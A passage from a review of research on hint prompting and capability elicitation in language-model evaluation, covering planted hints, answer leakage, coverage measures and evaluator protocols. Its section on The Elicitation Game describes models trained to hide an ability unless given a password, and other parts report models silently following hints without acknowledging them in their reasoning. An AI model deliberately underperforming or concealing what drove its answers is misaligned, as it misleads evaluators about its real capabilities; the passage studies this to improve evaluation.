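These percentages count only outputs in the required format, which greatly affects Gemini's results. On AIME, 73 of its 100 outputs were valid without a hint, and 50 of those were right. With the professor's wrong answer, only 35 were valid and 22 of those were right. Counting invalid outputs as failures increases the loss from 5.6 points to 28. On the same basis, the right answer in the restricted style gave no gain, since only 53 outputs were valid and 49 of those were right. Outputs had a limit of 3,000 tokens, and a model may have run out of space while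 trying to reconcile its own working with a conflicting hint. GPT-4o's figures are more reliable because at least 90% of its outputs were valid in every condition.

Marioriyad and colleagues made the wrong hints by multiplying the right answer by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, then adding or subtracting up to 100. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a wrong hint made this way could be obviously impossible. A model's own mistakes are usually more plausible, so resisting a random number is weak evidence that the model would drop an error from its own reasoning.

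#### Hints in the form of a calculation

Some of the professor hints on the three mathematics tests replaced the number with an arithmetic expression of two or four operators, which the model had to evaluate. The GSM-Hard results list accuracy first, then in brackets how often GPT-4o-mini judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Form of the hint | GPT-4o, right | GPT-4o, wrong | Gemini, right | Gemini, wrong |
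|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 74% (0%) | 73% (0%) | 89% (11%) | 45% (63%) |
| Two operators | 70% (26%) | 52% (21%) | 84% (92%) | 31% (89%) |
| Four operators | 71% (39%) | 40% (39%) | 85% (89%) | 30% (93%) |

Wrong expressions lowered scores much more than wrong numbers did. The model may treat an expression as part of a solution and build on it instead of comparing it with its own result. Right expressions helped less than right numbers, raising GPT-4o's AIME score by 7 or 8 points compared with 30. MATH-500 scores were less sensitive. Wrong expressions lowered Gemini's score there by 8 to 10 points and did not lower GPT-4o's.

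The models rarely mentioned a right answer that the prompt stated outright. With the professor's right answer, GPT-4o acknowledged the hint in 0% to 4% of its solutions on the mathematics tests and 17% on the logic test, while Gemini did so in 0% to 11% on the mathematics tests and 35% on the logic test. With restricted data, neither model acknowledged the hint in more than 6% of its solutions, although accuracy on the logic test was highest with that style. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the written reasoning whether a hint contributed to the answer. Gemini usually acknowledged hints given as expressions, but GPT-4o did so in fewer than 40% of cases on every test.

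### Whether right hints have a stronger hold

The planted answers help test whether a model keeps right hints more readily than wrong ones. One way is to compare the share of errors that right hints removed with the share of right answers that wrong hints spoiled. When the professor stated a bare answer, right hints had the larger effect in all eight combinations of model and test, except for Gemini on AIME if invalid outputs count as wrong. On MATH-500, for example, right hints removed 35% of GPT-4o's errors, while wrong hints spoiled 4% of its right answers.

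The pattern reversed when the hints on GSM-Hard were expressions. With four-operator expressions, correct hints fixed 10% of GPT-4o's errors, and wrong hints turned 41% of its correct answers into errors. For Gemini, the figures were 52% and 56%.

This comparison favors right hints because they can add right answers only on questions the model would otherwise miss, where it may have no firm answer and so accept almost any hint. To lower accuracy, wrong hints have to change answers the model had already got right.

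Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, counted how often models followed each kind of hint on the same 100 multiple-choice medical questions. Each hint was a flat statement such as "The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Right without a hint | Followed a right hint | Followed a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 100% | 80% |
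| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 99% | 85% |

The models followed right hints more often than wrong ones, by 14 to 26 points, but they would have chosen the right option on most of these questions anyway. Cases where the hint contradicted the model are more informative. The three models made 33 errors in total without hints and only one with right hints, so they accepted nearly all the corrections. They also accepted most of the wrong hints, which left their accuracy at 26% or less, so the advantage for right hints gave little protection against wrong ones.

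The flat wording probably contributed, since a model may treat such a statement as something the user wants it to accept. Models trained to reason at length can still be swayed by hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 of them with six subtler kinds of hint, and the average rate of switching to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 41.2% and QwQ-32B at 36.8%.

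Models are less likely to follow a hint when they can work out the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), three small models kept their original answers most often on AQuA's algebra problems and followed hints more often on everyday-knowledge questions. The smallest, Gemma-3-4B, followed hints most often. The most effective hint, labelled "consistency", was an answer already filled in for the model to explain, which is close to what a hint loop does. "Lie to Me" ranks hints with that label second from last, so their effect may depend on the model or the exact prompt.

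A hint can also influence a model's answer without the model visibly copying it. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning that a model had written with a hint and transplanted longer and longer portions of it into prompts without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, rather than jumping at one sentence. Hinted reasoning contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. QwQ-32B's use of "wait" fell by 25% in the second round of Multi-round Thinking, perhaps for the same reason.

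### Hints for small models

A hint can also point to a mistake or a next step without giving the answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether small models could write their own hints of this kind when given the right answer. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, logic and sports. When a model got a question wrong, it received its own reasoning, its wrong answer and the right answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences. It then tried the question again with only the hint added.

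Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. That is a small gain, given that the questions to retry were chosen using the answer key and no right answer could be lost. Replacing the hint with a bare statement that the previous answer was wrong raised accuracy by 2.45 points, so the hints may have added only about two points.

Even those two points are uncertain. The bare retry covered 31 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, and it asked for only the final answer, while the hinted attempts included written reasoning. The retry's gains also came mostly from questions with few possible answers. The average gain was 4.8 points on the sports questions, where learning that one of the two possible answers is wrong reveals the other, and 0.9 points on the two sets of word problems.

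Longer hints tended to produce smaller gains. Harder questions could explain both the longer hints and the smaller gains, but Igitkhanian and Arakelyan checked 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand and still found that the long hints were mostly noise. They conclude that small models cannot reliably recognize the flaws in their own reasoning. But writing a hint without giving away the answer is a separate skill, so a model could understand its mistake and still explain it badly.

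#### A separate hint writer

*HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one small model to write hints for another. GPT-5.2 first wrote step-by-step hints from the official solutions to 101 olympiad-style problems, and people checked and rewrote them. Hossain and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write similar hints. At test time, the hint-writing model receives the problem and the solver's working, but no solution. The solver receives one hint at a time and extends its working after each.

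For comparison, solvers also received hints for the test problems from GPT-5.2 and from the small writer before its training. The table pools results from four solver models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. NuminaMath here means 75 olympiad-style problems not used in training.

| Test | Problems | No hints | GPT-5.2's hints | Trained writer | Untrained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 75 | 38.7% | 62.3% | 48.3% | 31.7% |
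| MATH-500 | 74 | 62.5% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 29 | 10.3% | 44.0% | 22.4% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 15 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |

The untrained writer's hints lowered accuracy on NuminaMath and MATH-500, so working in steps cannot by itself explain the trained writer's gains. After training, the writer solved fewer NuminaMath problems on its own (38.7%, down from 44.0%), but its hints raised the original model's accuracy from 44.0% to 60.0%. This suggests that the solver had unused ability, although training on GPT-5.2's hints may also have taught the writer some mathematics.

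GPT-5.2 wrote most of its hints from the solutions to the test problems. On AIME 2024 they averaged 12 per problem, which amounts to an outline of the solution. For AIME 2025, however, GPT-5.2 had only the final answers, and its hints barely helped. This suggests that much of the gain elsewhere came from the official solutions, but 15 problems are too few to be sure.

Hossain and colleagues also report that their method beats a vote over eight samples while using far fewer tokens. That comparison uses GPT-5.2's hints, so only their method had access to the solutions. With the trained writer's hints, the DeepSeek solver still beat the vote, by 60.0% to 48.0% on NuminaMath (9 problems), 85.1% to 70.3% on MATH-500 (11 problems) and 34.5% to 20.7% on AIME 2024 (4 problems).

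When the trained writer also acted as the solver on AIME 2025, it averaged 9.2% over eight runs without hints and 0% with its own hints. This contradicts the paper's statement that the trained writer's hints never lowered accuracy on that benchmark. On AIME 2024, the solver's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 29.3% with its own hints.

### Answer leakage

A hint leaks when it gives away the answer it is supposed to help the model find. Zeinalipour, Sadeghi and colleagues say in *MultiHint-9K* that language models frequently leak answers when they write hints for students. Fu and colleagues describe no check for leakage in GPT-4's hints, so some of the 15 points on GSM8K may come from hints that contained the answer.

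Other studies try to prevent it in several ways:

- Igitkhanian and Arakelyan reject a hint that reveals the answer and ask for another, up to three times. If all three fail, they mask the answer in the text.
- Hossain and colleagues tell GPT-5.2 not to reveal the final answer or later steps, and people then review each hint.
- *HintEval* (2025), a software toolkit for hints, gives each one a leakage score. In one trial, its developers generated 2,500 hints with Llama-3.3-70B and removed the 286 that scored above 0.8.
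- Zeinalipour and colleagues have people set the standards and calibrate automated critics, which then send faulty hints back for revision.

A filter that searches hints for the answer itself misses those that leave only a calculation to do. For the question about Kyle's discounted book, "divide 19.50 by 0.75" would pass because it does not contain the answer, 26. The planted expressions in "Unspoken Hints" would pass too. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan acknowledge that subtle leaks can get through and that a strict filter can reject harmless hints, for example when the answer happens to be a number in the question.

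Leakage is also a matter of degree, since any useful external hint narrows the possible answers or removes a step.

### Graded help as a measure

Some evaluators use hints to measure how much help a model needs. *Graders should cheat* (2025) proposes this for problems so hard that most models score near zero and the differences between them are mostly noise. A language model extracts hints from the official solution, and the evaluator creates easier versions of each problem by including more of these hints. Two models that both fail without help can then differ in how many hints they need.

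Guided subtasks in agent benchmarks work similarly. The evaluator divides a long task into steps and asks for each in turn, which gives the model the plan. A model that completes the steps but fails the undivided task has not shown that it can find the sequence on its own.

In both designs, the score shows how close a model is to solving the task under one particular kind of guidance. It depends on the order and quality of the hints, and it may favor models that approach the problem as the official solution does. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), an interviewer gave models stuck on programming tasks minimal hints, such as a reminder that a required script was missing. The models improved only slightly, and reviewers found the hints only moderately effective, so the result could reflect either weak models or weak hints.

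*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of hints on two leading models from late 2026. The puzzles come from a website where people set riddles, ciphers and logic problems for one another, and some include hints from the setter. Each model attempted the same 255 puzzles with and without those hints.

| Puzzles | GPT-6.1 Sol, with hints | GPT-6.1 Sol, without | Claude Opus 5.5, with hints | Claude Opus 5.5, without |
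|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with hints (38 and 40) | 55.3% | 44.7% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Two or more hints (17 and 19) | 64.7% | 41.2% | 47.4% | 21.1% |
| None (209 and 214) | 78.5% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0. These are net losses of four and six puzzles, nearly all among the puzzles with two or more hints. The last row indicates how much noise there is, because its prompts were identical in both runs. There, 9 to 13 puzzles still changed from right to wrong, and about as many changed from wrong to right. At that rate, chance would typically shift the net result on 40 puzzles by about two. The effect is therefore probably real for both models, but the test is too small to show that one depends on hints more than the other.

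## Tests of whether a gain is elicitation or new capability

A hint method can raise a score in four ways. It can give the model more compute, through extra calls or longer answers. It can add outside information, as when GPT-4 writes the hints for a weaker model. It can put the answer in a form that the scoring script reads more reliably. Or it can get the model to use an ability it already had but did not use under the plain prompt. Only the last is elicitation in the strict sense, and most published gains could come from more than one of the four.

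### The case for counting compute as elicitation

Many evaluators use "elicitation" more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) counts as elicitation anything that improves a trained model's answers over a simple query. Its examples include giving the model tools, refining a response repeatedly, and choosing the best of several sampled responses. By that standard, a hint loop and a majority vote are both elicitation, whatever causes the gain.

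The argument for the wider use is that people who misuse a model can also pay for extra calls. According to *More compute, more capability* (2026), models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated what a determined user could do.

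It is therefore reasonable to include compute when judging risk, but the strict sense is more useful for judging hints because it separates their effect from that of the extra calls.

### Repeated answers with and without outside information

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) separated the effect of more attempts from the effect of outside information. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on five benchmarks and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model learned only that each answer had been saved. In the other half, it learned whether each answer was correct (or received a partial score, on HealthBench), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, the model was invited to refine its answer or try something different.

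The table shows how many points the models gained between their first submission and the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Not told whether right | Told whether right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions, no multiple choice | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | +8.4 | +12.4 |
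| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | +5.3 | +7.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, 15.9 of the 25.2 points depended on a one-word verdict from the answer key. Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on that benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath sample had just 12 problems, so it was unlikely to show one.

Even the gains without feedback are higher than one should expect from a hint loop, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success if any submission was right, whereas a hint loop has to return a single answer. When they scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct solutions. Accuracy after a hint round therefore depends on both whether the model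 reaches a right answer and whether it returns that answer.

### The coverage test

A hint loop may do no more than select an answer that the model already gives some of the time. To check this, an evaluator can sample the plain question many times and see whether the right answer turns up. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) defines coverage, or pass@k, as the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the usual estimate is

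pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer.

Suppose a model answers two questions 20 times each, without hints. It gets one right three times and the other never.

| Number of samples, k | Coverage, solved in 3 of 20 | Coverage, solved in 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% |
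| 3 | 40% | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% |

A hint loop with three calls then answers both questions correctly. On the question with three successes, three independent attempts would include a right answer 40% of the time. Suppose the evaluator repeats the loop many times on that question. If it succeeds in 35% of runs, good selection among independent attempts is enough to explain the result. If it succeeds in 80%, the hints must be making the later attempts better than independent ones, because even perfect selection among independent attempts would succeed only 40% of the time.

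The question with no successes is harder to interpret, because 20 failures do not prove that the model cannot solve it. With a true success rate of 5%, all 20 samples would fail 36% of the time, and the result is compatible with any rate up to about 14%. One success by the loop could therefore be luck. Luck would not be a good explanation for 12 successes in 20 runs, because even at a rate of 14%, a run of three attempts would include a right answer only about 36% of the time.

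If the model generated the hints itself, success on that question would still be elicitation, not new capability. The weights are the same and no outside information was added, so the model already had the ability, but the plain prompt almost never brought it out. The coverage test separates selection from reach, which is producing answers that the model almost never gives without the hint.

#### Coverage and the published hint gains

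The original papers on the three hint methods report accuracy, not coverage. Their voting results give a lower bound on coverage, because a vote can only choose an answer that appears in at least one sample. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 scored 77.7% in a vote over 20 samples without hints, so its coverage at k = 20 was at least that high. Its greedy score with progressive hints was 71.6%, which is 6.1 points below that bound.

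Selection could therefore account for the whole 4.6-point gain, but this is uncertain. The totals are not enough to tell whether the questions the hints corrected were among those the samples had covered. A typical hint loop also makes only two or three calls, far fewer than the 20 samples, so a fair test would use coverage at k = 2 or 3.

#### Guessing

Coverage means little on multiple-choice tests. Five random guesses at an AQuA question include the right option 67% of the time, and 20 guesses include it 99% of the time. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 20 random guesses would include the right one only 2% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), a training-method paper, excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its coverage analysis for this reason.

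A coverage test could therefore say little about Self-Hint's large gains on AQuA unless the experimenter removed the answer options.

#### The choice of k

At k = 1, coverage is ordinary accuracy. As k grows, it gives more and more credit for questions that the model solves very rarely. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this precise with a measure called Cover@τ, the share of questions that the model solves with probability at least τ. Coverage is a weighted average of it:

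pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k gives every threshold τ the same weight when k = 1, but when k = 20, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 3.4%. As k grows without limit, pass@k counts every question that the model has any chance of answering correctly, and a model that samples its words at random has a tiny chance on nearly every question.

A model with a 15% chance of solving each question has the same accuracy as one that always solves 15% of the questions and never solves the rest. At k = 20, where a question counts as covered if any of 20 attempts is correct, the first model covers 96% of the questions and the second still covers 15%. But the first model is no use to someone who needs answers that are right at least half the time. Reporting coverage only at one large k would hide this, so a curve over several values of k is more informative.

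### What coverage studies have found

Researchers have mostly used coverage to study training, where the same question arises. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Gemma 3 4B went through three rounds of self-evolution, in which a model learns from its own outputs. On KK, a set of logic puzzles, its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its coverage at k = 32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 2.5 points and coverage by 0.2.

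The model had become more likely to give answers it could already reach. On the logic puzzles, accuracy started 47 points below coverage, which left plenty of room for this kind of gain. A hint loop that only selected among reachable answers would also raise accuracy and leave coverage flat.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The original models could already sample the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, could add new ones. Training can also reduce coverage while raising accuracy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tries to explain and prevent this.

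This pattern does not always hold. On four mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with *INFUSER* stayed ahead of its original version at every k up to 128, which suggests that it could reach more solutions. But on BBEH's general reasoning tasks, the original version overtook it beyond k = 4.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) is a better template for testing hints because it compares two ways of using the same weights. It tested models on factual questions with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 samples in each mode. Reasoning raised coverage for all the models and datasets, and the gap often widened as the number of samples, k, grew. If reasoning had only made reachable answers more frequent, repeated sampling without it should have caught up. However, samples with reasoning use more tokens, so equal k does not mean equal compute. Replacing reasoning with a self-generated hint in the same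 experiment would directly test whether hints let a model reach answers it otherwise could not.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Coverage gives no independent measure of how much ability a model has, but the experiment in *The Elicitation Game* does. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to perform badly on a task unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows the full ability, so they could measure how much of it each technique recovered without the password. They also built a harder version using circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing.

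The researchers tried few-shot prompts, prefilled replies (the tester writes the first words of the model's answer), steering (the tester changes the model's internal activity as it runs) and fine-tuning (further training). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the harder kind of model. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

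The results show that prompting can recover an ability on one kind of task and fail to recover it on another, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Because the techniques did not include a hint loop, the results do not show how much a second round with a hint would recover.

The design would suit such a test. If a locked model scored 30%, the password raised this to 60% and a hint loop raised it to 36%, the loop would have recovered a fifth of the hidden ability. But a locked model is trained to give bad first answers, and the loop would feed those back as hints. An ordinary model has no such training, and its first answers are often close to correct. A poor result on a locked model would therefore give, at best, a lower bound on how much hints can help other models.

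### Prompting compared with training

*INSPIRE* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hint prompt with training on the same task. In the CounterMath benchmark, a model judges whether a mathematical statement is true or false, and it can often refute a false one with a counterexample. The standard prompt told the model to reason step by step, and the hint prompt told it to reason by giving examples. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is averaged here over true and false statements.

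| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | F1 | Examples that fully match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 38.67 | 14.31% |
| Hint prompt | 39.13 | 15.95% |
| After training, standard prompt | 45.91 | 17.30% |

The hint raised F1 by 0.46 and training raised it by 7.24. Each figure comes from a single run, so the effect of the hint could be zero.

The last column suggests why the hint did so little. The hint produced more than half of training's improvement in matching examples, but only 6% of its improvement in F1. Getting the model to try an approach was apparently much easier than getting it to draw the right conclusion from it.

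The other 6.78 points do not measure new capability, because training might have brought out an ability that one sentence in a prompt could not, as fine-tuning did with the locked programming models. Training also brought in outside information. The model first trained on reference solutions, then rewrote such solutions in its own words to make further training examples. F1 after the next stage of training was 43.05 when that stage used both the rewritten solutions and the model's unaided attempts, and 40.40 when it used only the unaided attempts. The comparison between prompting and training also provides little evidence about hint loops, because the hint was one general instruction and contained nothing about the specific question.

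#### Hints that make learning possible

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, used hints during training and removed them for the test. They started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

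With a success rate p and G attempts, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model's success rate on a problem is 1%, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 8%. If a hint raises the success rate to 50%, that chance rises to about 99%. A hint that made the problem too easy would also be useless, because all eight attempts would succeed.

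SAGE adds a hint when all attempts at a problem have failed, and makes the hint more detailed if further attempts also fail. The model writes the hint after reading a reference solution. Liao and colleagues call this a self-hint, but it contains outside information, unlike the self-generated hints in Progressive-Hint or Self-Hint prompting. A faster version, SAGE-Light, sets the level of detail based on the model's results in the previous pass through the training problems.

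The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints. The last column gives the share of training problems that the model never solved during training.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SAGE-Light | SAGE | Never solved, GRPO and SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 40.2% and 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 41.9% | 42.3% | 10.3% and 8.2% |
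| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 1.3% and 1.0% |

Hints improved on ordinary GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points. The gain was largest for the weakest model, which learned nothing from two fifths of the problems without hints. Part of the gain may come from extra compute, since SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B. SAGE-Light took only 1.2 times as long and beat GRPO by 0.8 points on that model.

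This gain came from training, which changed the weights, so it is not elicitation. The hint affected the final score only through what the model learned from it. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model gained a new ability or learned to use an old one more reliably. Telling these apart would require measuring coverage before and after training. The result does not support the claim that a hint at test time reveals hidden ability, even though both methods use the term "self-hint".

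### What evaluators ask of elicitation

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, proposed a rule for deciding which failures a tester may repair (METR, 2024). It calls failures "spurious" if they are easy to fix and unrelated to ability, such as formatting errors and software bugs. Testers should try to reduce the other, "real" failures on practice tasks but must leave them alone in the final test. A failure caused by missing advice is spurious if the advice would help on every task, because the tester could put it in every prompt, but real if the advice is about one particular task.

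Under this rule, a tester may use Self-Hint's instruction to check the plan for errors, because it goes with every question, but not a hint that GPT-4 wrote for one question, which would repair a real failure and inflate the score. Answer hints differ from question to question, but they appear to be allowed because the procedure that produces them is always the same and the model supplies the content. METR's examples of spurious failures include an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, and a second round is one way to fix that.

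METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories hold up. The guidelines also allow basic fine-tuning, so they define elicitation more broadly than the strict definition does. As an extra check, they suggest trying the procedure on a password-locked model, as in *The Elicitation Game*.

METR currently chooses the tools and repairs spurious failures on a small development set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, and checks for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. In its protocol, AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, try prompting techniques that might help, and report both negative and positive results. Since its work on compute, AISI also tests leading models at several token budgets to find the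 point where a larger budget no longer lets them complete harder tasks.

The most detailed advice on data is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. These proportions are a starting point, and a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. Evaluators should record every change they try and why, and report the model's reasoning effort with the result.

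The document calls tuning a prompt on the same questions used to report results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Self-Hint and Progressive-Hint Prompting were both tuned this way to some extent. A prompt that fits the test questions by chance can produce a gain that comes from none of the four sources. Detecting such a gain requires fresh questions, because neither a vote with equal compute nor a coverage test would reveal it.

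## How to control a comparison across models

A model can seem to gain little from a method because its baseline already contains part of what the method adds. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for chain-of-thought in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. The baseline is a direct answer, which should contain no written reasoning, but in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning.

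They therefore obtained the direct answer in two ways. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they gave the same instruction but also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. They ran 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of logic and language tasks), using 24 randomly drawn prompt templates for each condition.

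When told to show no working, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions. About two thirds of these long answers in mathematics contained reasoning. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the baseline in which it was asked to show no working, and by 16.0 points over the baseline in which it was forced to show none. The 2.7-point gain understates how much written reasoning helps this model, because the model had mostly been reasoning already when asked not to.

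Models differ in how often they do this, so switching the baseline changes how they rank by gain. The switch reversed the order of about one in five pairs of models. Changing only the template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs on these three benchmarks.

Ariel and colleagues also tried estimating the gain over the requested baseline by multiplying the gain over the forced baseline by the share of requested answers that are short. This correction assumes that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. For Qwen4-Max it gives 16.0 × 0.21, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The table shows how many pairs of models are ordered differently under the forced and requested baselines, before and after the correction. Right answers in the wrong format count as correct in the table.

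| Benchmark | Pairs of models | Ordered differently | Ordered differently after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 406 | 87 | 53 |
| MATH-500 | 406 | 80 | 25 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA | 406 | 84 | 88 |

The correction failed on HotpotQA, which Ariel and colleagues had held back to test their findings. Answers there are often long names, and only a fifth of those above 16 tokens contained reasoning, so length was a poor sign of reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added little on that benchmark, so small differences between the baselines were enough to reorder the models.

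The forced baseline is not neutral either, because beginning a model's reply can itself change how well it answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% with the requested baseline and 50.7% with the forced one, even though it hardly ever gave long answers with the requested baseline.

### What carries over to hint prompting

The finding applies directly to hint studies that use answer-only prompts, such as the standard prompts of Zheng and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues. Solved examples add a further complication. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found that five examples with bare answers lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, which lowered accuracy only in the requested baseline, where the models had been free to reason.

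Most hint studies start from chain-of-thought, however, and there the argument is an inference. A model that already checks its work in its first reply should show a smaller gain from a hint loop, because the loop has less to add. Nobody seems to have measured how often models check themselves in the baseline and compared that with their gains from hints. An evaluator could have a judge model count the first replies that check a candidate answer. A simple count of words or tokens would need testing on each new task first, given the failure on HotpotQA.

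The figure of one pair in five does not apply to hints, because chain-of-thought often added tens of points in that study, while hints usually add fewer than five. When gains are smaller, their order probably changes more easily.

### The arms a hint study needs

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. Seven arms separate the main explanations for a gain from hints.

| Arm | What the model receives | Explanation it can rule out |
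|---|---|---|
| Single answer | the question | none, since it only sets the starting accuracy |
| Plain re-asking | the question again, with the wording of the hint prompt but no hint | a second attempt or a better prompt is enough |
| Irrelevant hint | a note of similar length and form with no information about the answer | any extra text is enough |
| Own hint | the model's earlier answer, plan or idea | none, since this is the method under test |
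| Right hint | the answer from the key | the model ignores hints |
| Wrong hint | a plausible wrong answer | the model copies any hint |
| Vote at matched compute | the question, several times | the same compute works as well without hints |

Suppose a model scores 60% with a single answer, 61% when asked again, 62% with an irrelevant hint and 65% with its own hint. The usual comparison, between its own hint and a single answer, shows a gain of 5 points, but only 3 depend on what the hint contains. If voting with the same compute scores 66%, it is the better method, even though the hint's content helps.

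Re-asking without hints needs the same stopping rule as the hint loop, because the rule alone can raise accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, independently on each call. If it answers until two consecutive answers match, it ends on the right one 66% of the time, after about three calls on average. On such questions, the stopping rule could account for all of a 6-point gain from a hint loop.

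The second request also must not reveal that the first answer was wrong, because the model can then rule out that answer. In the bare retry by Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, Gemma-2-2B gained 13.9 points on five-option logic questions but only 0.2 on GSM8K.

As an irrelevant hint to compare with an answer hint, the experimenter can use a note such as "this is question 412 on the list", which has a similar form but makes no claim about the answer. "The answer is near to 412", with a number from another question, is random but also wrong, and a model may follow it. For a plan, the experimenter can use one that the model wrote for a different question.

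*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) reports that such placebo controls are rare in work on self-repair and applies them to small models that write programs. After a failed attempt, the models received either information about the error or a placebo with the same structure but no useful content, and wrote four new programs in each condition. At least one program passed the visible tests on 10 of 40 hard tasks with the real information and on 12 with the placebo. İşcan credits the content only if a method beats both the plain baseline and its placebo, and this one did not. With so few tasks, the result doesn't show that the error information was useless, and İşcan doesn't claim that it was.

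A fair negative result also needs a well-made hint. The checklist in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey, requires studies that report self-correction failing to use strong correction prompts. It also requires studies that propose a new method to include baselines that use comparable compute.

### Fixed and tuned prompts

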